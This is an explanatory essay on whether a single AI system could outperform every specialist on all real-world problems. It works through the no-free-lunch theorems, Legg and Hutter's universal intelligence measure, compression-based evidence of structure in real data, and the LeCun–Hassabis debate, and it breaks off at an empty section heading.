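# Could One AI Be Best at Every Problem That Actually Exists?

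## The question and the theorem behind it

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, and that the same is true of machine-learning algorithms. Wolpert (1996) proved the version for learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, and Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the version for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. People often cite the theorems as a reason to think that no single AI could be best at everything. The usual reply is that an AI faces only the problems that come up on Earth, or at most in our universe, and one general system might be best at all of those.

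Forecasts of AI depend on whether that reply works. If it does, one system could in principle surpass all others at everything, and its owners would have little reason to use anything else. If it fails, even a very capable generalist (a system built or trained for many kinds of problem) will coexist with specialists that are each better at the one kind of problem they were built or trained for.

Prominent researchers disagree in public about what the theorem applies to, though none of the sources below disputes the mathematics. In December 2025, The Decoder reported an exchange between Yann LeCun of New York University, who denies that general intelligence exists, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis did accept that the theorem constrains any practical, finite system. *AI Must Embrace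 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, cites the theorem in arguing that AI should specialise. By contrast, an online explainer, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, argues that the theorem has basically nothing to do with artificial general intelligence.

### The theorem for search

The smallest useful example has three boxes, A, B and C, each holding a 0 or a 1. Someone opens the boxes one at a time, trying to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill the boxes. Each way is a function, a rule that gives every point (here, every box) a value, and is one "problem" in the theorem's sense. Here is how two search orders perform on all eight.

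| Contents of A, B, C | Looks needed in the order A, B, C | Looks needed in the order B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 001 | 3 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Excluding 000, which has no 1 to find, leaves seven functions. In the order A, B, C, the first look succeeds in four of them, the second in two and the third in one, so the average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 7 = 11/7, or about 1.57 looks. The order B, C, A succeeds on a different set of functions at each look, but the counts are the same, as they are for every other order. Letting the first value decide which box comes next doesn't help either, because three of the seven functions have a 0 in the first box, and two of those have a 1 in whichever box comes second.

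Wolpert and Macready proved that this holds for any finite set of points and any finite set of values. Let f be the unknown function. Let a be a search algorithm, which they define as a rule that takes the points visited so far, with their values, and picks a new point. Let d be a particular sequence of values that might turn up in the first m looks. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

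where both sums run over all possible functions f. In words: if all functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values.

We can see why by counting. With n points and k possible values, there are kⁿ functions. For a fixed algorithm, a sequence d of m values determines which m points the algorithm visits, because each choice depends only on what came before. It also fixes the values at those points. Each of the other n − m points can take any of the k values, so exactly k^(n−m) functions produce d, whichever algorithm is running. For the three boxes, there are 2² = 4 functions that give a 1 at the first look, 2¹ = 2 that give a 0 and then a 1, and 2⁰ = 1 that gives two 0s and then a 1, which are the counts in the table. Wolpert and Macready extended the result to algorithms that choose at random.

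Any score that depends only on the values seen must therefore have the same average for every algorithm. For example, a hill climber, which keeps moving to the highest neighbouring point, does no better on average than an algorithm that keeps moving to the lowest, even when the goal is to find a peak.

The theorem holds only under certain assumptions. It weights every function equally, including the great majority that have no pattern. It also counts only visits to distinct points. Many real search programs forget where they have been and revisit points, and Wolpert and Macready wanted to keep that waste out of the comparison. The algorithm must treat the function as a black box, learning about it only from the values it returns. This excludes branch-and-bound methods, which use the scores of partial solutions. Running time is not part of the comparison. The requirement that everything be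 finite is milder, since any digital computer that stores numbers in 32 or 64 bits meets it.

Equal weighting is the easiest of these to attack, because hardly anyone believes that real problems are drawn evenly from all functions. But the theorem was never offered as a claim that they are. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and for proving things about uneven distributions. Write P(f) for the probability that f is the problem at hand. An algorithm's expected performance is then an inner product: its result on each function times that function's probability, summed over all functions. An algorithm does well when it is "aligned" with P(f), meaning that it performs well on the functions that are likely to occur. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest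 route through a set of cities, have presumably produced algorithms aligned with the kinds of route that researchers care about.

The fact that real problems have structure is therefore not enough to dismiss the theorem. It means that P(f) is uneven, but it doesn't show which algorithm the unevenness favours. Wolpert proved a second version that averages over all possible distributions P(f) instead of over all functions, and the algorithms tie again. Someone who thinks one system could be best at real problems has to say something about what their structure is and why that system would exploit it better than every rival on every problem.

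### The theorem for learning

The learning theorem is about prediction, and the same three boxes can illustrate it. Suppose a learner opens A and B, finds a 1 in each, and must guess what is in C. Two functions fit the evidence, 110 and 111, and they are equally likely. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right if the function is 111, and one that expects it to break is right if the function is 110. Over all eight functions, each rule guesses C correctly four times. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* makes the same point with a die. If someone rolls a die to choose each output of a function, knowing some of the outputs doesn't help in guessing the next.

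Wolpert's 1996 paper is about off-training-set error, a learner's error on cases that were not in its training data. For scoring rules such as zero-one loss, where a wrong answer counts as one and a right answer as zero, algorithm A has the lower expected error on "as many" targets as algorithm B does. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists the conditions: the data contain no noise, the score is the misclassification rate, and only unseen cases count.

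That last condition serves the same purpose as the rule against revisiting points. A learner can score perfectly on its training data by memorising it, just as a searcher can return to a good point it has already found, but neither result shows how well it handles something new. Strauss and Balasubramanian trace the versions for search, optimisation and generalisation to one basic insight in *No Free Lunch*, and add that people misunderstand the theorems remarkably often.

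The most uncomfortable example involves cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the method that predicts it best. Wolpert points out that one could instead choose the method that predicts it worst, and that over all possible targets, the wins and losses of this "anti-cross-validation" against cross-validation balance out when weighted by size. Yet no sane scientist would use it. Wolpert explains this by saying that scientists share an assumption about which problems occur in the world, one so natural that nobody debates it, though nobody has managed to write it down.

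Wolpert also applies the theorem to science as a whole. Each input is a way of setting up an experiment, and each output is the result. The function f is then the laws of physics, and averaging over all functions means averaging over all possible universes, most of which have no regularity a scientist could use. A scientist whose methods work well in some of those universes does worse in the rest. People live in only one of them, which is why the choice of problems matters so much.

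### Four classes of problem

A problem class is the set of problems on which someone compares algorithms. Four classes come up in arguments about AI, each a subset of the one before: all computable problems, the problems that can arise in our universe, those that arise on Earth, and those that people care about.

The class of computable problems contains everything that a computer program could specify. It includes every function in the theorem for search, since each is defined on a finite set of points and a program can print it as a table. So a measure over this class can include every problem the theorem covers and still give a different result, by weighting those problems unequally.

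If physics is computable, the problems that can arise in our universe form a smaller class. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law that is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Size is a further limit. Almost all functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to every string of 300 binary digits are too large to ever occur as a whole. A typical one has no description much shorter than its full table, which has 2³⁰⁰ entries. That is about twice the 10⁹⁰ bits that the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates the observable universe can register.

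The problems that arise on Earth, with its particular chemistry, climate, organisms and institutions, form a much smaller set still, and people care about only some of them. For example, nobody needs to predict where each raindrop will land in an empty field.

Goldfeder and colleagues use a slightly different division, sorting definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether they cover anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They consider human ability a poor boundary because many useful tasks lie outside it, such as echolocation, which some animals do well and people do not. They first invoke the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that cover anything computable. How far the theorem counts against narrower definitions depends on which problems remain in scope.

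### A measure over the widest class

Legg and Hutter proposed a way to score any agent over all computable problems at once. They picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which the agent tries to accumulate. Chess fits this scheme, and so does betting on coin tosses. The "universal intelligence" of an agent π is

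Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and it halves with every extra bit of program. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

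Some such unevenness is unavoidable, because there is no way to spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth. People who answer 10 show a simplicity bias, a preference for explanations that can be described briefly, and the measure rewards agents that share it.

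Specialists score low. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, has a very high V in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. By construction, no agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in by how simple the environment is and how well it fits the agent's experience so far, then acts to maximise expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. The rankings of other agents can also shift with the choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer used to measure program length.

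Legg and Hutter briefly answer that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, because they do not weight environments equally. They say a more general theorem might limit computable agents, but they know of none. Their answer is mathematically correct, but it shifts the argument to the choice of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. Wolpert makes a related complaint about people who try to refute the theorem using program length. They assume a distribution that favours short programs and then find that some algorithms do better under it, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

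### Three ambiguities

"Best" can mean two things. A system is best on every problem if no other system with the same resources does better on any single problem in the class. It is best on average if no other system has a higher average score over the class, given some weight for each problem. In the box example, suppose that only 100 and 110 ever occur. A searcher who opens A first succeeds in one look on both, so that plan is best on every problem. Now add 001. With equal weights, the best plan on average is to open A and then C, which takes one look on each of the first two functions and two on the third, an average of 4/3. But any searcher who opens C first does better on 001, so this plan is best on average but not on every problem. Which plan is best on average also depends on the weights. If 001 occurred 60 per cent of the time, opening C and then A would average 1.4 looks, compared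 with 1.6 for opening A and then C.

Counting wins and adding up margins can rank two algorithms differently. In the table above, the order B, C, A is faster on three functions and the order A, B, C on only two. Their totals are equal because A, B, C wins one of its two by two looks, while every other margin is a single look. Wolpert and Macready note that, in general, one algorithm may win slightly on many functions while the other wins heavily on a few. The Santa Fe Institute likewise summarises the theorems as allowing one algorithm to be a bit better in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest. Legg and Hutter's Υ is an average, so an agent with a high Υ could still lose to Deep Blue at chess.

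The word "single" is also ambiguous. It might mean one neural network, or it might include a composite system, which contains or calls several specialists and chooses among them. The theorem does not distinguish between the two. Wolpert observes that a scientist who uses cross-validation to choose among a fixed set of learning algorithms is following one rule that turns data into predictions, and so counts as one learning algorithm. Legg and Hutter also disregard what goes on inside an agent, and would accept a gigantic table of precomputed answers if it performed well enough. The difference may well matter to someone who wants to know whether specialists will persist, since a composite could be the best system available and still consist largely of specialists.

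A comparison between a generalist and a specialist is fair only if both have the same resource budget, meaning the computing time, memory, energy and data they may use. Much of the theory ignores most of these resources. The search theorem counts only looks. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition because people do not normally judge intelligence by what it consumes. A rat that could learn and solve problems at a human level, for example, would not seem more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Their measure does, however, reward agents that learn quickly from data.

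Goldfeder and colleagues, by contrast, base much of their argument on a limited budget. A system that divides finite energy among more tasks has less for each, and the share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. They report that Hassabis and Elon Musk defend the generality of the human brain by saying that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain ever has enough, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The two sides assume different budgets. A generalist that needs a thousand times the energy to match a specialist's score on a task is equal to the specialist on Legg and Hutter's measure of that task, but may perform far worse when both have the same energy supply.

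## The case that one system could be best at real problems

People who think one system could be best at every real problem accept the no-free-lunch theorems but argue that most of the problems the theorems average over don't matter. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses the same picture of possible universes as Wolpert and argues that a general AI only has to perform well in ours.

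That argument is incomplete, because Wolpert's second version of the theorem shows that uneven odds alone don't favour any particular algorithm. Defenders of the idea therefore try to explain what structure real problems have, where it comes from, and why one learner could use it in seemingly unrelated fields.

### Nearly every possible problem is noise

Suppose someone picks a string of n binary digits at random. There are 2ⁿ such strings, but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs that are at least k bits shorter than the string. So the chance that any such program produces the string is less than 2^(1−k). Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so nearly all strings have almost no pattern to find.

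Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, turn this counting argument into a theorem about learning. Take n examples, and give each one a label chosen at random from C possible labels. Let p be a classifier, a program that assigns a probability to each label. Its cross-entropy, CE(p), is the average penalty it pays for giving the correct label a low probability, and guessing evenly among the labels costs ln C. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

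CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c),

where K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. The subtracted part is roughly what a classifier can gain by storing some of the labels inside its own program. With a million yes-or-no labels, even guessing costs about 0.693. A classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe can improve on that by only about 0.0007, leaving c aside. Averaging over all possible datasets therefore means averaging mostly over datasets from which nobody could learn anything.

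*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) makes the same point about functions. Almost all of them look like random noise, and both neural networks and human brains would fail to learn them. On this view, a good general learner can do badly on the great majority of possible problems without anyone noticing.

Cryptography is an awkward exception. Lin and colleagues note that it is designed to produce patterns that look random, and that many people would like to predict them. A cipher and its key make a short program, so their output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a learner without the key may find no pattern in it. A problem can therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be very hard to learn.

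### Evidence that real data share structure

Goldblum and colleagues first show that ordinary datasets are far from random. They used bzip2, a standard compression program, to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and a collection of speech recordings to 8.36 gigabytes, counting the program needed to unpack them. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed sizes were 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. If all text datasets of the reviews' original size were equally likely, the chance of getting one that compresses as much as the reviews did would be less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

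A learner usually has to predict labels, however, so it matters more whether the labels can be compressed once the inputs are known. Any model that assigns probabilities to labels can serve as a compressor, because a standard coding method spends few bits on a label that the model considers likely. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels and a model always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Each label then costs about 0.15 bits instead of 1, or 1,520 bits in all. If the model itself takes 2,000 bits to describe, the total comes to about 3,540 bits, well below the 10,000 needed to list the labels directly. In general,

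K(Y | X) / n ≤ CE / ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c) / n,

where K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels Y from the inputs X. However large the model is, its share of the cost per label shrinks as the dataset grows. Any model that does better than guessing will therefore compress the labels if there are enough of them.

Goldblum and colleagues tried this on tables of data from OpenML, a public repository. They first cut every class to the same size, since a table in which nearly every row has the same label would be easy to compress. Small neural networks compressed the labels of most of the tables into much less space than a plain list would take. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, did the same for two standard collections of small photographs. These results rule out random labels with great confidence, but on their own they don't show that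 tables and photographs have any structure in common.

To test that, Goldblum and colleagues gave tables to a network designed for pictures. A convolutional network is built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither assumption holds for a table of airline delays, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. The researchers turned each feature into a pixel, filled any leftover space with zeros and trained a small network to predict the labels. They also used tables from other fields, such as data on which online links people click.

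The networks generalised well to rows they had not seen. To find out why, Goldblum and colleagues compared the test error with a mathematical limit on how bad it could be. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where "test error" means the expected error on new cases and K is the compressed length of the trained network in bits. For example, if a network compresses to 1,000 bits and has learned from 100,000 examples, then with 99 per cent confidence its test error exceeds its training error by at most about 6 percentage points. At 10,000 bits the limit rises to about 19 points. For the tables, the limit came close to the measured error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success, although the assumptions built in for images were wrong for this data.

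This is their best evidence that one learner can work in unrelated fields. But it compares the image network with a theoretical limit, not with the best methods for tables. It shows that an image network can learn from a table, but not whether a method built for tables would have done better.

### A bias towards simple sequences

Another set of experiments tested language models for the same simplicity bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas that use only addition, multiplication, division that discards remainders, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A researcher can list all such formulas up to a certain size and find the shortest one that produces each sequence, which can't be done in general with a full programming language.

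They then measured the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 models gave to sequences of different complexity. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, roughly as the weights do in Legg and Hutter's measure. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gave more probability to simple sequences than much smaller versions did. It also became confident after receiving less of a sequence.

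GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of text, so the bias might have come entirely from its training. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, with parameters set at random. Each version generated one ten-digit sequence of 0s and 1s, and they measured its complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. A string of ten 0s has complexity 1, and a string of alternating 0s and 1s has complexity 2. The untrained versions generated simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained versions of GPT-2 had an even stronger bias.

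In another test, Goldblum and colleagues drew 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each of three sources: untrained models, trained models and chance. On average, both kinds of model produced simpler sequences than chance did. Untrained models could even predict the next symbol when the true sequence was simple. But by Wolpert's theorem, their accuracy averaged over all 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits must be exactly one half.

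So part of the bias comes from the network's design and exists before any training. But repeating a short block is a very limited kind of simplicity. A network that tends to output 0, 1, 0, 1 has some advantage on regular data, but discovering a law of physics would take far more than that tendency.

These models are also old (GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020), and today's leading systems are far more capable. If the trend within the GPT-3 family has continued, newer models may have a stronger bias towards simplicity, though that is an extrapolation.

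More recently, Batterman and Woodward (2025) considered what kind of simplicity matters. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, they argue that networks generalise from images because images have particular statistical properties. Brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and this mixture looks much the same at every scale. It appeared, for example, in photographs two earlier researchers took of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Most pictures are also unambiguous, since few things look halfway between a cat and a dog.

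Batterman and Woodward add that learning can fail when current networks are trained on data without these properties. This supports the optimists' claim that success depends on structure in the world. It also suggests that some of the useful structure is much more specific than a short description length, and that other kinds of data may lack it.

### One learner for small and large datasets

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single learner can suit both small and large datasets, because it can be flexible and still favour simple answers until the data rule them out. They are answering a common objection that different amounts of data call for different models, since a flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small dataset and a rigid one can't make full use of a large dataset.

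Their simplest example fits a curve to points. They allowed a polynomial of high degree but added a penalty that grows with the square of each term's degree, so the curve bends only when the better fit outweighs the penalty. This polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one when data were scarce, and as well as a high-degree one when data were plentiful. They got a similar result by blending the outputs of two image networks, one better on small datasets and one better on a large dataset, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. They also calculated that a program could choose among a great many models automatically with little loss of accuracy.

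Goldblum and colleagues don't claim that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, is the final universal learner. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. Transformers have failed on simple problems with recursive structure, in which a rule applies to its own results. Even when a model writes out its reasoning step by step, it can hold only a limited amount of text at once. Goldblum and colleagues suggest giving future models external memory and letting them spend more computation on harder inputs.

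### Where the structure might come from

If real problems share structure, physics may explain why. Lin and colleagues consider greyscale pictures with a million pixels, each taking one of 256 values. There are 256^1,000,000 possible images, and a complete rule for telling cats from dogs would need a probability for each one, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with thousands or millions of parameters classify such images well. In effect, they replace v^n numbers with something closer to v × n, where v is the number of values and n the number of pixels.

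Lin and colleagues explain this by asking what kinds of probability distribution nature produces. Let p(x) be the probability of observing data x. They work with H(x) = −ln p(x), which is large when x is improbable. Physicists call H the Hamiltonian and interpret it as energy. One can write H as a sum of terms, each containing a single variable or a product of two or more. Without restrictions, the sum can have infinitely many terms.

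In physics the sum is usually short. The equations for electromagnetism, fluids and magnets have terms of order two to four, meaning that at most four variables are multiplied together. The standard model, which describes the known elementary particles, has order four. Locality shortens the sum further, because things directly affect only what is next to them. Symmetry shortens it too, because the same rules apply at every place and time.

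Lin and colleagues show how much this helps, using the example of a microphone that records air pressure n times. If H has order two, specifying it takes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 numbers. That falls to 2n if each reading interacts directly only with its neighbours in time, and to 3 if the rule is also the same at every moment. For 1,000 readings, the count goes from 501,501 to 2,000 to 3.

Neural networks are good at computing such sums. The key operation is multiplication, which four artificial neurons can perform to any desired accuracy. Each neuron applies a curved function to its input, and near a suitable point that curve is close to a parabola. Since (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, adding and subtracting the outputs of four neurons gives a result proportional to u × v. A network can then build any polynomial by repeated multiplication and addition, and a simple polynomial needs only a small network.

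Lin and colleagues use a further idea, hierarchy, to explain why networks with many layers work better than shallow ones. Complex things usually arise through a series of simpler steps, as when particles form atoms and atoms form molecules. In their example from cosmology, about ten numbers describe the early universe. Those numbers determine a pattern of density fluctuations described by about 10,000 numbers. That pattern shapes a map of ancient radiation, and after further steps a satellite records about a trillion numbers. A deep network may be able to reverse such a process one step at a time.

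Combining those steps into a single layer can require far more neurons. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers together, which is more than a million neurons for 20 numbers. A deeper network that multiplies them two at a time needs 19 multiplications, or roughly 80 neurons.

The argument has limits, several of which Lin and colleagues state. A simple system will generally look complicated if we observe only some of its variables, or a scrambled version of them. Whether locality still holds depends on the application. Their analysis also covers only what a network of reasonable size can represent, not whether training will find the right parameters.

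Language and music are harder to derive from physics than pictures of galaxies are. Lin and colleagues expect data made by people to be more complex than data from simple physical systems, but still to resemble nature much more than they resemble random functions. That is plausible, but an argument from resemblance is weaker than the one they give for physical systems.

LeCun accepts much of this picture of the world. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he describes science as a hierarchy of levels that runs from particles through cells and organisms to societies. Using quantum field theory to predict a conversation would take an impossibly large calculation, so people describe conversations at a higher level and ignore most of the detail. LeCun wants AI to learn such descriptions too, with short, detailed predictions at lower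 levels and longer, vaguer ones at higher levels. But he says that deciding which level to use for each problem is a separate matter. A general learner could benefit from this hierarchy, but it would also have to master many different levels.

### Many methods have become a few

The history of machine learning gives some practical support to the optimists. Researchers once built separate techniques for each kind of data, such as one for summarising the directions of edges in a picture and another for sorting documents by topic. Neural networks replaced many of these techniques, at first with different designs for images and for sequences such as text. According to Goldblum and colleagues, transformers can now handle all of these tasks, and a single transformer achieved the best known results on small tables of data.

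The differences between designs may also be small. Goldblum and colleagues report that 280 characters of code can specify an image model close to the best of its time, and that a few lines can express important symmetries. A general learner could in principle contain many such designs with little extra code.

But two transformers trained on different data are still two systems, so a shared design doesn't mean that one trained model does best at everything. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though he hopes for more generic ones in future. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods that make good use of computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect that as computing power grows, researchers will need less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from concentrating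 on proteins.

A method that works well on one kind of data can do poorly on another. LeCun had long advocated self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data. He expected it to work on video, and was surprised that it succeeded mainly on text. He explains that a model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He proposes predicting a simplified description of the scene instead of every pixel. If this works, it may give the optimists another general method, but he proposed it because the existing one had done poorly on video.

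### General, universal and efficient

Optimists also need to say how broad the class of real problems is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines "generality" as the ability to handle new tasks across the range of human experience. "Universality" would extend this to any task that could practically be tackled in our universe. He explicitly distinguishes this from the theorem's "any task at all", because our universe has particular laws and so is itself a specialised environment.

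Chollet's universality is close to what the optimists have in mind, but he doesn't consider it a reasonable goal. He compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim across lakes, but is useless on Venus or in interstellar space. Minds are also broad in some ways and narrow in others. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, but find it much harder in three and effectively can't do it in four.

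This is good evidence that human intelligence isn't universal, but weaker evidence about machines, which need not share human habits or our limited memory. Chollet allows that people might build systems that generalise better than humans do. He objects more broadly that anyone building a general system must first choose which tasks it should cover, and that valuing one range of tasks over another is subjective.

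The public exchange between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 depended on similar definitions. LeCun used chess to argue that human intelligence only seems general. The Decoder reported him as saying that people are bad at the game because they can't search or remember enough possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He called both brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

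LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to a news report carried by Webull, a trading platform. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing complete, meaning that it could in theory run any program, but said that it is highly inefficient at most computational problems under real constraints. Goldfeder and colleagues are willing to assume only for the sake of argument that brains are approximately Turing complete, and call this far from obvious.

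If "most computational problems" means most possible functions, LeCun's reply faces the same objection as the theorem, because most of those functions are noise and being inefficient at them hardly matters to people. Chess is different, because it is a highly structured game that people care about. LeCun remarked to Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat most people at it, so a very cheap specialist can defeat a powerful generalist on a real problem.

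Hassabis's argument also has a gap. A vast number of possible systems could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, including many that would be hopelessly slow. Having that ability doesn't determine which system would do best with the same limited resources. Hassabis and LeCun don't disagree about whether machines will overtake people. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would eventually match human intelligence in all domains.

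### Good at everything is not yet best at everything

Shared structure can explain how one learner could be good at every real problem. To be best at every one, it would also have to match every specialist, and a specialist can use both the shared structure and whatever is particular to its own problem.

In the microphone example, suppose a specialist handles only sounds for which locality and symmetry hold exactly. It can assume both properties and estimate just three numbers. A generalist that must also handle signals without those properties has up to 501,501 numbers to consider, and needs data to determine that three are enough. The specialist has an advantage when there are few recordings, but the generalist may catch up when there are many, and a tie would be enough for it to count as best.

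Goldblum and colleagues give some reason to think a specialist's advantage may be small. A generalist with a mild preference for symmetry might need little data to detect it, and they cite work in which transformers learned to respect symmetries more closely than networks with the symmetries built in. In theory, a general learner also has some advantage over others when simple problems are more likely, although *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) warns that this advantage need not be big.

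A generalist could still be worse than specialists on some problems, or even all of them, and the experiments described above don't rule this out. For example, a system could score 95 per cent on each of a hundred real tasks, while a different specialist scores 96 per cent on each one. The generalist could have the best average of any single system and still not be the best at any task.

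## The case that specialists will always win somewhere

Sceptics need only one real problem on which a specialist does slightly better than a general system with the same resources, even if the general system is good at everything. Most sceptics expect such problems to exist because they think improving one ability usually weakens another.

### Minds as sets of trade-offs

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like loudness, that machines will one day have more of than people. He doubts that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on one scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, far beyond any human's ability, but it is much worse than us at other mental tasks. Kelly expects AI to develop similarly, into hundreds of new kinds of mind, many better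 than people at particular things and none general-purpose.

Kelly bases this on an engineering rule that he applies to everything made or born: "You can only have tradeoffs." A mind that did everything would resemble a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately and none very well. He adds that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

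The existence of many kinds of ability doesn't by itself rule out a system that is best at all of them. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of centre fielders in baseball, who must run, throw and hit. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the reply's author at all three. Similarly, a mind that scores 9, 9 and 9 on three abilities is better than one that scores 5, 5 and 5. The lack of a single scale is a bigger problem for people who expect intelligence to grow exponentially, because, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) notes, an exponential curve needs an ordered scale on its vertical axis.

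Kelly's case therefore depends on the trade-offs, which become unavoidable only once a design is as good as its resources allow. Sharpening a blunt Swiss army knife improves every blade, and a poorly trained AI can likewise improve at many tasks at once. Kelly gives examples of trade-offs but no evidence that they affect all mental abilities, and he accepts at the end of his essay that he could be wrong.

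Kelly has a stronger argument about time. Like LeCun, he objects that general-purpose computers are equivalent only in theory, and that under real limits the physical machine affects what a system can do well. He uses this to argue that AI running on silicon won't think as people do, but the same reasoning favours specialists. Chips designed only for Bitcoin mining do far more of the calculations mining needs per unit of energy than a general-purpose processor does, partly because they leave out the circuits for everything else. If energy and hardware count towards the resource budget, Bitcoin mining is a real task on which a specialist wins.

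The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) uses numbers to illustrate a trade-off between abilities. In its example, minds have social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100, and a mind's overall power is the product of the three scores. Suppose the following three minds take equal effort to build.

| Mind | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
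| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partly specialised | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Highly specialised | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores favours balanced minds, but the most lopsided of the three is still the most powerful. Each mind is also the best at something. The balanced one leads in science, and the partly specialised one leads in spatial ability.

The obvious answer is to join specialists, which the post's author considers a strong objection, but the parts might not fit well. Suppose one mind scores 100, 5 and 5 and another scores 5, 100 and 5. If the combined mind scored only 21, 21 and 5, its power would be 2,205, less than either specialist's 2,500. If they joined perfectly, it would score 100, 100 and 5, and its power would be 50,000. These numbers are invented, and the author still believes that general intelligence is possible, but they show how much depends on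 whether one system can combine abilities without losing much of either.

### An organism that nobody could build

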